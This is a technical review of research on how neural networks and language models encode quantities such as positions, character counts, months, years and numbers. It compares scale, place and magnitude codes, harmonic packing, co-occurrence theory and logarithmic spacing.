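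They also built a toy version of the scale code, in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. After the tokens a, b and c, the state is

h = a + 0.4b + 0.16c

In the sum a + 0.4b + 0.16c, the largest part is a, so the network outputs a. When a comes back as input, the network subtracts it, which leaves 0.4b + 0.16c, and now b is the largest part. The scaling factor, here 0.4, has to be below 0.5 so that the later tokens can never outweigh the current one, even if they are all the same token. The ninth token enters at a scale of only 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how long a sequence can be.

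Csordás and colleagues explain the effect of size by the number of directions each code needs. Giving each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions its own direction takes 270 directions, but a 64-dimensional state has at most 64 perpendicular ones. The scale code needs only 30 directions, one per token.

But the number of dimensions is only part of the explanation. A second set of networks received blank inputs while repeating, so they had no fed-back tokens to subtract. With 64 dimensions, they still repeated nearly every sequence, but now the pair edit worked 95% of the time and the scale edit 41%. With 128 dimensions, the position edit scored 100%, compared with 1% in the original networks. So 64 dimensions are enough to store the sequence in separate directions. The original networks of that size used scale because they were short of dimensions and could also read the tokens off one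 by one.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the same code in a network that repeats English words, phoneme by phoneme. The network is an LSTM, a related recurrent design, with 128 hidden units, chosen as the smallest configuration that repeated all 30,000 training words perfectly. As in the scale code, each phoneme changes the state less than the one before. But the direction of the change also varies with position, so the same phoneme's contributions at distant positions are nearly perpendicular.

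Momeni and colleagues then edited the state to turn real words into invented ones. An edit that combined a shrinking scale with a steady rotation produced the right phonemes 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the earlier scale edit and 17% for the better of two subspace edits. Most of the improvement came from the fourth position onward, where the shrinking scales are too close together to separate positions well. Momeni and colleagues tested only one network size, and suggest checking whether the rotation from one position to the next approaches a right angle in larger networks. If it does, the scale code of small networks and the separate directions of large ones would be two ends of a continuum.

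### Scale as a label for position

Marking a token's position by scale is different from encoding a number as a magnitude, because no single direction in the repeating network represents position. We have to measure the state along b's own direction to find where b came in the sequence, and along a different direction for c. The measurement for b is 0.4 if b came second and 0.16 if it came third. If b came both second and third, the result is 0.56, which doesn't match any single position.

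The network also has more to store than a model that counts characters, because it must store the tokens at nine positions at once, while a character count has only one current value. Nine positions alone would need only nine perpendicular directions, but with 30 possible tokens at each position, the total is 270. A transformer needs to store even less because its attention heads can look back at earlier tokens. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect a magnitude code for the character count in a narrow transformer. They do suggest that networks with spare dimensions tend to use separate directions for separate positions.

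### Packing many values into few dimensions

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute its shape to packing. Suppose the vector for each of 150 counts should be similar to those of its neighbors and perpendicular to all the others. The similarity matrix would then have a narrow band along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vectors with 150 dimensions can match this matrix exactly, but with fewer dimensions the best approximation keeps only the matrix's top eigenvectors, which are the patterns across the 150 counts that contribute most to it.

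The mathematics is simplest if the counts lie on a circle, with 150 next to 1. The eigenvectors are then a constant and pairs of sine and cosine waves, the harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle over the 150 values, the second completes two, and so on. A narrow band needs many harmonics. When only the slowest ones remain, the band widens and ripples appear on both sides of it. With the first three harmonics at equal strength, the similarity of two counts that differ by d is

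s(d) = [cos(2πd/150) + cos(4πd/150) + cos(6πd/150)] / 3

The similarity between two vectors starts at 1, falls below zero at a difference of 19 and reaches −0.44 at 31. It then climbs to just above zero at 53 and drops again to −0.33 at 75, on the opposite side of the circle. The average vectors in Claude have similar ripples. Neighboring counts have similar vectors, more distant counts have vectors with negative similarity, and the similarity turns positive again farther out.

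Adding harmonics makes neighbors easier to tell apart. With only the first, a count's inner product with itself exceeds its inner product with its neighbor by

1 − cos(2π/150) ≈ 0.0009

With harmonics 1 to 3 equally weighted, the gap is about 0.0041. That is about 4.7 times the gap with the first harmonic alone, because for small steps each harmonic's contribution grows with the square of its number, and (1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3. In general, K equally weighted harmonics use 2K dimensions and multiply the gap by (K + 1)(2K + 1)/6.

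| Harmonics | Dimensions | Gap between neighbors, relative to one harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1–3 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1–6 | 12 | 15 |

Truncating the band matrix gives faster harmonics less weight than slower ones, so the gain is smaller than it would be with equal weights. With weights in the ratio 3:2:1, from slowest to fastest, three harmonics would improve the gap by a factor of 3.3.

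Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without eigenvectors. They simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere, in spaces of 3 to 8 dimensions. The points had a fixed circular order. Each point attracted its nearest neighbors in that order and repelled all the others, and friction slowed the points until they settled. In one run in six dimensions, the attraction reached six neighbors on each side, to match the error of about 5 characters in Claude's count. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities formed two rings around the diagonal band. In three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam on a baseball. Adding dimensions or shortening the reach of the attraction makes the curve bend more.

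Both calculations assume that only neighboring values should be similar, which is the similarity pattern of a place code. They explain what a place code looks like when dimensions are scarce, but not why a network would learn one. They also don't predict a magnitude code when very few dimensions are available. If we keep just one wave of the first harmonic, cos(2πn/150), the counts 10 and 140 get the same value, whereas a magnitude code would give them different values.

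How the model uses the count also constrains the curve. Claude's boundary heads need a matrix that slides the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that no such matrix exists for most tightly bent curves, including those from the simulation, but one does exist for a curve made of harmonics. Claude's curve is close to this form, since harmonics explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

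Noise also limits how many dimensions are useful. If the model's estimate of the character count is off by about 5 characters, its position on a fast harmonic becomes almost random. For normally distributed errors of this size, averaging leaves 82% of the third harmonic's amplitude, 58% of the fifth's and 11% of the tenth's. The model could therefore encode the count with more than three harmonics before noise made the extra ones useless. This fits the idea that the model uses dimensions sparingly, though harmonics weakened by noise would also be less useful.

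### How many dimensions a count occupies in open models

If the number of dimensions used to encode a count depended on the model's total width, wider models should spread the count over more principal components. Sinii and Balagansky measured how much of the variance between the average vectors for 150 character positions lies in the first three components. They used the layer of each model where a linear probe predicted position best.

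| Model | Width | Variance in the first three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 78.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 95.3% |

In all the models except GPT-2, three components hold 94 to 98% of the variance in the representation of the count, although the widest of them have more than five times as many dimensions as the narrowest. Todd and colleagues measured a similar share, 96.8%, in Llama 3.1 8B. The two Pythia models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same data, and the share is slightly higher in the wider one.

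GPT-2 has the same width as Pythia 160M, so width can't explain the difference between them. Doubling the number of components from three to six raises the share of GPT-2's variance they explain to only 81.7%, so the variance is spread across many components. GPT-2 rarely breaks lines correctly, and a linear probe predicts its character position poorly (R² = 0.363), so the scattered variance is probably mostly noise and other information rather than a finer code for the count.

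In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one turn in the plane of the first two components every 154 to 155 characters, close to the length of a line. These two components therefore resemble the first harmonic in the worked example, which separates neighbors least. Claude 3.5 Haiku's six-dimensional curve seems to use the faster harmonics more. That could reflect a more precise count, but Gurnee and colleagues also mixed many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. Anthropic also has not published Claude's model width.

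Within a single model, different quantities occupy different numbers of dimensions, as Bassi and Tomar found for table columns and the size of numbers. So a quantity's share of the model's width seems to matter more than the total width.

In one sense, a wide model has plenty of room for separate directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calculates how many directions fit into a given width if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 40 million, so a separate direction for each of 150 counts would use very little of the available room. But this is an upper bound and doesn't show how many directions a model uses.

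Nearly perpendicular directions also interfere with one another when many are active at once, so features can share dimensions with the least interference when they are rarely active together. But every token on a line has a character count, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the count's subspace is active so often that other features can't easily share it. Six dimensions for the count may therefore take up more of the model's capacity than six directions for rare topics would.

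### Correlated features in narrow layers

Researchers can also train networks of different widths to store many features at once, which they call superposition when the features outnumber the dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied mostly independent features, but found that correlated ones sometimes merged into a single feature, much as principal component analysis would combine them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

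They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The input was a list of 12 features, each on or off, arranged in a cycle like the months so that neighbors tended to be on together. The width of the narrow layer determined the arrangement:

| Width of the narrow layer | Arrangement of the 12 features |
| --- | --- |
| Below 6 | A circle in order |
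| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All perpendicular |

In the circle, a feature's neighbors help rebuild it because they are usually on at the same time. With opposite pairs, one feature gives its partner a negative value, which the network's output units set to zero. With 12 dimensions, no feature needs to share a dimension, and the vectors no longer reflect the order of the cycle.

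Perpendicular vectors are a place code with the narrowest possible bumps, and the circle is a code with very wide ones. More dimensions lead to more separate directions, as in the GRUs, but the bumps don't narrow smoothly the way they do in the packing calculation. The autoencoder only has to rebuild each feature, so it gains nothing from keeping neighbors similar once it can store them separately.

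Weight decay works against this separation. Storing d features separately takes a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m. For 12 features on a circle, the total is 2 instead of 12. Prieto and colleagues also found the effect in real text, using autoencoders that record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia. The clusters of related words weakened as the narrow layer grew to 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Norm penalties also favored the line in Singh's comparison task, so experiments need to vary width and weight decay separately.

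The width at which order disappears also depends on the words. In narrow layers, both the months and the first ten Roman numerals were in order. As the layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals stayed in sequence. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences to how often words occur and how they correlate. Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, lay among words with related meanings, so an orderly arrangement doesn't mean that the layer stores the words precisely.

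Factors other than scarcity and correlation can also produce an ordered code. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. To show the second kind, they trained a network to judge the direction from one US city to another, such as whether Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network still learned directions in its representation space for the cities' coordinates, and a linear probe predicted the locations of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

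These coordinates are magnitude codes, and they use less than 10% of the available dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues replaced all the other dimensions with their averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, it fell to 22%.

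## Which values occur together in text

Prieto and colleagues attribute the circle of months in their narrow autoencoders to the text, where January occurs near February and December more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of observation into a theory that derives the shape of the value curve for months, years and places from how often words occur together. If the theory is right, the text can lead a model to use one code even when no task requires counting or comparing.

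### From word counts to embeddings

Suppose we count how often two words appear within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the resulting probability of the pair i and j, and P_i the probability of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this chance level:

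M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

An entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often. Entries always lie between −2 and 2.

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word from these statistics alone. They pull together the vectors of words that often meet and push the others apart. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, proved what a close approximation of word2vec learns. It makes the dot product of each pair of vectors match the pair's entry in M* as well as the number of dimensions allows. The best match uses the eigenvectors of M*, the patterns across the vocabulary that M* only rescales when it multiplies them. A model with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest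 eigenvalues, and the coordinate of word i along pattern m is

√λ_m · φ_m(i)

where φ_m is the eigenvector and λ_m its eigenvalue. The shape of a value curve in such a model is therefore a question about the eigenvectors of a table of counts.

### Why the components are sines and cosines

The 2026 theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two values. January and February, for example, should appear together as often, relative to chance, as November and December. For the months, M*_ij is then a function C(d), called the *kernel*, of the number of months d between i and j.

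Take N values on a loop and a wave that completes k cycles around it, cos(2πkj/N). To multiply this wave by row i of M*, we add up the contributions of the values at every distance d from i:

Σ C(d) · cos(2πk(i + d)/N)

The addition formula splits each term into a product of two cosines minus a product of two sines. The kernel is the same for d steps forward and d steps back, but sin(2πkd/N) changes sign, so the sine products cancel. This leaves

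cos(2πki/N) · Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/N)

The first factor is the wave we started with. The second is the same number for every i, so the wave is an eigenvector and this number, λ_k, is its eigenvalue. The same steps work for the sine wave and give the same eigenvalue. Each k therefore contributes a pair of coordinates to the embedding of value i:

√(2λ_k/N) · (cos(2πki/N), sin(2πki/N))

The pair with k = 1 places the months on a circle. The pair with k = 2 goes around twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle.

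These are the same harmonics as in the packing calculation for Claude's character count, except that here the text supplies the similarity matrix.

### How the width of the kernel affects the code

Karkada and colleagues don't sort value curves into place and magnitude codes, so we have to infer what their theory implies for that choice. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two embeddings equals C(d), at least if M* has no negative eigenvalues. The similarity of two values then falls off with distance exactly as fast as their co-occurrence does.

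For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential kernel, exp(−d/σ), fits well. They use coordinates from −1 to 1, so a loop has length 2 and σ = 1 is half the loop. On a loop, the kernel adds up all the ways of getting from one value to the other, since "January" near "April" can mean last January or next January. With many values on the loop, the squared amplitude of harmonic n is

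a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

For σ = 1, the first three squared amplitudes are 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02. For σ = 0.1, they are 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11, so the second and third harmonics are much closer in strength to the first. The table compares the two cases, with similarities measured after subtracting the average vector.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance in the first sine-cosine pair | 59% | 20% |
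| Variance in the first three pairs | 82% | 48% |
| Pairs needed for 90% of the variance | 6 | 22 |
| Cosine similarity a twentieth of the loop apart | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A tenth of the loop apart | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| A quarter of the loop apart | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Half the loop apart | −0.48 | −0.11 |

With the narrow kernel, similarity falls to its minimum a quarter of the way around the loop and stays there to the far side, as in a place code. With the broad kernel, similarity keeps falling all the way to the opposite side, and the slow first pair dominates. The result is closer to a periodic code whose period is the whole loop. It isn't a magnitude code, because a direction that rises steadily through the year would put December far from January.

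Real months seem to lie between the two cases. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, computed M* for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The four largest eigenvalues form two pairs, 2.17 and 1.59, then 0.88 and 0.76. The theory predicts equal eigenvalues within each pair, so the symmetry is only approximate. The first pair has 2.3 times the variance of the second. For twelve values on a loop, an exponential kernel gives that ratio when σ is about 0.3, or just under two months. The first pair then accounts for about half the variance.

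This estimate is rough because the exponential doesn't fit the co-occurrence of a month with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that the misfit shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount, without changing their order. But it changes their shares of the variance, which distinguish a broad code from a narrow one.

### Years and other ranges with two ends

Years and number lines don't close into a loop, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case for the exponential kernel. The components alternate between sines and cosines, with frequencies k_n that depend on σ. Their squared amplitudes follow the same formula, with k_n in place of πn. Plotting one component against another gives the looping figures that an oscilloscope draws from two tones.

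The first component is sin(k₁x), where k₁ is the solution of tan k = −σk between π/2 and π. For σ = 1, k₁ is 2.03, and the component rises through the middle 77% of the range and falls slightly near both ends. For σ = 0.1, it rises only through the middle 55%. As σ grows much larger than the range, k₁ approaches π/2 and the component rises across the whole range.

A steadily rising first component looks like a magnitude code, but distances tell us more. In this theory, the squared distance between two values d apart is

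2·(1 − exp(−d/σ))

If σ is tiny, every pair of values is equally far apart, as in a place code with the narrowest possible bumps. If σ is much larger than the range, the squared distance is almost exactly 2d/σ, and so proportional to the number of steps, as in a staircase magnitude code, where each step switches on one more unit. So as the kernel widens, the embeddings move from a place code toward a magnitude code.

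They never fully reach the staircase, because for every finite σ the distances violate the inequality that holds when all units rise or fall steadily. For whole numbers with σ equal to two steps, the squared distance from 3 to 9 is 1.90, well below 2.62, the sum of the squared distances from 3 to 8 and from 8 to 9. With σ equal to 100 steps, the two figures are 0.1165 and 0.1174, a difference too small to detect in any real measurement.

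An exponential kernel can't produce a straight line either, because it has a sharp peak at zero distance. A very broad kernel with a rounded top, such as a bell curve, would make the squared distance grow with d², so the values would lie almost on a line. Whether a magnitude code is straight or a staircase therefore depends on how co-occurrence changes with distance among the closest values. The months can't settle this, because even adjacent months are a twelfth of the loop apart.

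### Why a linear probe still finds the year

A linear probe can read the value from waves because a weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error for loops and for higher-dimensional grids that wrap around. On a loop, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of components the probe uses.

Open ranges are easier because the line doesn't have to jump back to its starting value. The table gives the R² of a probe that uses only the first component, for many evenly spaced values.

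| Kernel width σ | Variance in the first component | R² of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.95 |
| Much larger than the range | 61% | 0.99 |

Even with the narrow kernel, which gives a place-like code, the top five components together reach an R² of 0.95. The theory therefore predicts that a probe for the year will succeed with either code.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on the others, repeating this 100 times for each number of components. As they added components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. When the number of components reached 60, the probe could fit its 60 years exactly, and its error on the other years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this peak.

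### Months, years and places in trained models

Karkada and colleagues built their own word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. How often two months, or two years, occurred together depended mostly on the interval between them. The embeddings of the months formed the predicted circle and saddle, and those of the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves.

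The exceptions have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb. In the corpus that Storan and colleagues used, it occurs about six times as often as the other months, and only 16% of its uses passed their test for referring to the month. After they discarded the rest, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions of the months rose from 0.90 to 0.96. With shuffled month labels, it was 0.35.

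The theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia roughly half of them are negative. Karkada and colleagues extend the proof to cover this case. They find that the simple version still predicts the relative amplitudes of the curves' components, but usually not their absolute scale.

The same shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. When the model is given prompts such as "The month of the year is May", its activations place the months on a circle. May starts out of place and moves to its correct position over successive layers, but without the context it stays out of place in every layer. The years form a curve like the one in the word embeddings. Because Gemma splits numbers into digits, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also have similar vectors, which the theory doesn't predict.

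Karkada and colleagues compared representations of the 48 contiguous US states with a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states' centers. They chose the model's two parameters by eye. The leading components vary slowly across the map in this model, in word embeddings, in a text embedding model and in Gemma. The researchers left out Gemma's first component because it mainly separated two-token state names from the rest.

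Storan and colleagues found faster waves in a much larger model. They reanalyzed activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, from prompts about which objects are close together in the sky. If the model had stored only the three coordinates of each position, its components would vary as slowly as possible across the sphere. The first four components match these coordinates with a cosine similarity of 0.92 after alignment. But the next several match waves that vary twice as fast, with a similarity of 0.73, and still faster ones follow. Five of the seven models they examined have the same ordering. By the reasoning above, the fast waves make the code more local than coordinates alone would.

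Whether objects close together in the sky are also mentioned together depends on the kind of text. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, the objects' co-occurrence had almost no correlation with their distance in the sky (0.01), because the names usually refer to something else. In four old observing guides totaling 131,000 words, the relation was clear enough to produce a recognizable sphere.

Other researchers have found that the link between similarity and distance holds more widely. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that the cosine similarity of two representations can encode the distance between them along the value curve. Their tests on text embeddings and language model activations support this. For several concepts that vary smoothly, Bhalla and colleagues found curves on which neighboring points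 have similar meanings, and showed that these curves influence the model's behavior.

### A version for next-token prediction

A theorem about word embeddings doesn't automatically apply to language models, because they learn to predict the next token and their vectors change with context. Du, He and Su (2026) study a simplified version of next-token prediction in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*. They ignore how the earlier layers produce the final vectors, treat those vectors and the output weights as freely adjustable, and limit their total squared length.

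If a model is asked when someone who starts a project on Monday will finish it, and the likely answers are the next few days, then changing Monday to Tuesday shifts all the probabilities by one day. Du and colleagues prove that with this symmetry, the similarity of two weekdays' output vectors depends only on the interval between them. If the answers are interchangeable, like favorite colors, every pair of output vectors is separated by the same angle, as in a place code with no overlap between neighbors. Open models such as Mistral 7B approximately show both patterns.

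The proof extends the symmetry to the last layer of a language model, but symmetry alone does not determine whether the code is broad or narrow. That also depends on how quickly the probabilities fall off with the interval, which σ describes in the theory for word embeddings.

### Deleting the co-occurrences of months

If the circle came only from months that occur near each other, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues' abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the matrix instead of the text. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which made all 144 month-month entries of M* zero, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited matrix.

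The months, leaving out May, still formed a circle in the right order. Their dot products also came close to the original month-month entries, which the embeddings could no longer have learned directly.

This happens because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. December and January end up with similar vectors because they occur near similar words, even if they never occur near each other. The model could reproduce the 144 zeros exactly if it had as many dimensions as words, but with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, it can store only the strongest patterns, including the seasons.

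Karkada and colleagues make this precise with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a season t_i when it is most frequent:

P(i at time t) = P_i · (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i · P_j · (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(d) is the average of g(t)·g(t + d) over the year. Co-occurrence then depends only on the distance between two words' seasons, so the symmetry that the first theorem assumes follows from the hidden variable.

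The model also explains why the deletion has so little effect. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing a block of 12 by 12 entries, none larger than 2, can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

The researchers tested this by building embeddings from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with the month-month entries set to zero. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months stayed out of order. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words, and seasonal words worked better than random ones.

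This result also changes the explanation for the kernel's width. A word's frequency, plotted against the time of year, is much like a tuning curve, and K is broad if these curves are broad. If each were a bell curve of width s, K would be a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide. A place-like code for a quantity would then require many words that occur mainly within a narrow range of that quantity, not just value words that rarely appear together. To test this inference, researchers could generate artificial text from a hidden variable, vary only the width of g, and measure how the code changes.

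### Where the theory stops

The theory predicts only the distances between embeddings, so it can't explain why one neuron's response is bell-shaped and another's rises steadily. It also doesn't cover statistics that involve more than two words at a time, which language models learn too.

The city experiment by Prieto and colleagues showed that an ordered arrangement doesn't always need co-occurrence. They also trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, again using each pair only once. The network still placed the numbers on circles, because sines and cosines help it compute the answer. It kept 94% accuracy when the researchers replaced everything outside the circles with averages, but dropped to 3% when they removed the circles.

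The task can also override the geometry expected from text statistics. Todd and colleagues asked a language model which month comes a given number of months after another. Co-occurrence would suggest a loop of 12 months, but at layer 18 the model represents the sum with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as it might for ordinary addition. Training the model on this task sharpened only those periods.

The theory applies even less to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because no word in the text means "42 characters into the line" and so there is nothing whose co-occurrence could be counted. Yet the count's curve has the same harmonics as the curve for years. The proof for loops explains how this is possible, since it requires only that similarity depend on distance, whatever the reason. Harmonics in a value curve are therefore poor evidence that word statistics produced them.

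## How often each number occurs in text

Small numbers are far more common in ordinary writing than large ones, so a language model encounters them more often. Efficient coding, an old idea in neuroscience, holds that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to the values it encounters most often. For numbers, this predicts log compression. The main evidence from language models comes from *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, where Jon-Paul Cacioli examined how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange numbers, durations and distances, with Qwen2.5 7B as an exploratory third model.

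### From frequency to spacing

Suppose a network places each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of fixed length, and noise blurs every position equally. Neighboring numbers are easier to tell apart where the line is stretched, that is, where the slope φ′(n) is large. Wu and colleagues maximize the average of log φ′(n), weighted by the frequency p(n) of each number. A little extra length near n raises this average in proportion to p(n)/φ′(n). At the optimum this ratio has to be the same everywhere, because otherwise moving length from one place to another would help. The slope is therefore proportional to the frequency. If frequency is proportional to 1/n, then

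φ′(n) = c/n

φ(n) = c·log n

with φ(1) = 0. The table applies the same rule to other frequencies, for numbers from 1 to 1,000.

| Frequency proportional to | Share of the line for 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A constant (linear spacing) | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| 1/n^0.77 | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| 1/n (logarithmic spacing) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1/n² | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |

Cacioli counted 6,046,515 whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/n^0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n, arguing that any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic spacing. The derivation doesn't support such a wide range. With an exponent of 0.77, a number's position on the line grows as n^0.23. With an exponent of 0.5, it grows as the square root of n, so the numbers from 1 to 10 take up only 7% of the line.

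The prediction also depends on which text we count and what the system is optimized for. *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) assumes that numeral frequency falls as 1/n², which would put nine tenths of the line below 10. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, derive the best spacing for several goals. Maximizing information gives the rule above. Minimizing the average squared discrimination threshold, the smallest difference detectable from the code, makes the spacing follow the square root of the frequency, at least for units with bump-shaped tuning. Under that goal, logarithmic spacing requires frequencies of 1/n², and the measured exponent gives a scale of n^0.61, which is closer to linear.

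It is also unclear why a rule derived for a noisy line of limited length should apply to a transformer. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer a possible reason in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*. They show mathematically that training a network by gradient descent, the usual method, makes it more sensitive to common features even when nothing limits its coding resources. Their trained networks recognized objects in images, so the result makes a similar effect for numbers plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

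### Distances between numbers in three models

Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged the activation vectors for each number, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. In Llama's best layers, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, and 0.51 to 0.69 with the differences between the numbers themselves. Straight-line fits had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithmic differences and 0.14 to 0.32 for the plain differences.

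Logarithmic spacing fit better than linear spacing in all 16 layers of the second half of both Llama and Mistral. It also fit better in the 14 layers tested in Qwen, though less closely, with rank correlations mostly below 0.8. Cacioli also fitted a power of n and got an exponent of about 0.01 in all three models, where 1 would mean linear spacing and values near 0 mean logarithmic spacing. The information-maximizing rule predicts an exponent of 0.23 from the corpus count, which would be much weaker compression. The three exponents may be nearly identical because they reached the lower limit of the fitting procedure.

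Digit count is an alternative explanation, because it rises by one with each factor of ten and so roughly tracks the logarithm. When Cacioli separated the two, log n accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances and digit count for 8 to 15%.

Llama's tokenizer has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers, while Mistral's splits every multi-digit number into digits. Cacioli took Mistral's vectors at the last digit, which is 0 for 16 of the 17 multi-digit numbers in the set. That 0 has the same embedding in 20 as in 700, so attention has to bring in the earlier digits. Mistral's logarithmic spacing therefore can't come just from the embeddings of whole numbers, as it could in Llama.

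The results for durations and distances are harder to interpret. The 19 durations ran from one second to a year in mixed units, and the vectors for different amounts in the same unit were more alike than those for equal amounts in different units. Because seconds, minutes, hours and days are spaced by large ratios, a model that ordered only the unit words could appear to space durations logarithmically. The corpus count covered only whole numbers, so it doesn't show how often each duration occurs.

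Cacioli's more direct test of precision measured the distance between neighboring values in the set. The predicted trend appeared for numbers in Llama, but not in Mistral or Qwen. Even the trend in Llama is doubtful support for efficient coding, because the test counts a short distance between neighbors as high precision, but with a fixed amount of noise, a longer distance makes neighbors easier to distinguish.

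### The dispute between logarithmic and linear

Two earlier studies seem to contradict each other. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Number Representations in LLMs* that language models compress numbers, while Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) concluded in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that the encoding is linear.

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models prompts that repeated numbers in the form "a=a, b=b, x=" and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. Using numbers near powers of ten, they measured how the step from one power to the next changes along a single direction. Their index is 1 if each step is as long as the one before, which means the spacing is logarithmic, and 10 if each step is ten times as long, which means the spacing is linear. They computed the index along the first principal component and along a direction fitted to predict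 the number itself.

| Model | Index along the first component | Index along the fitted direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The first component shows logarithmic spacing or even stronger compression in most of the models. Llama 3.1 8B's index means little because its numbers are poorly ordered along that component (rank correlation 0.41). The fitted direction shows weaker compression in every model because the fit favors directions that spread large numbers apart. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that such supervised methods can hide the compression.

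The difference between the two columns suggests that the value curve bends, although the researchers often took the two measurements from different layers. If the curve were a perfectly straight logarithmic line, every direction not perpendicular to it would give the same spacing, and the two indices would agree. String length may also contribute to the ordering, since random letter strings of matching token lengths were well ordered in Pythia and Mistral, with indices of 0.53 and 0.60.

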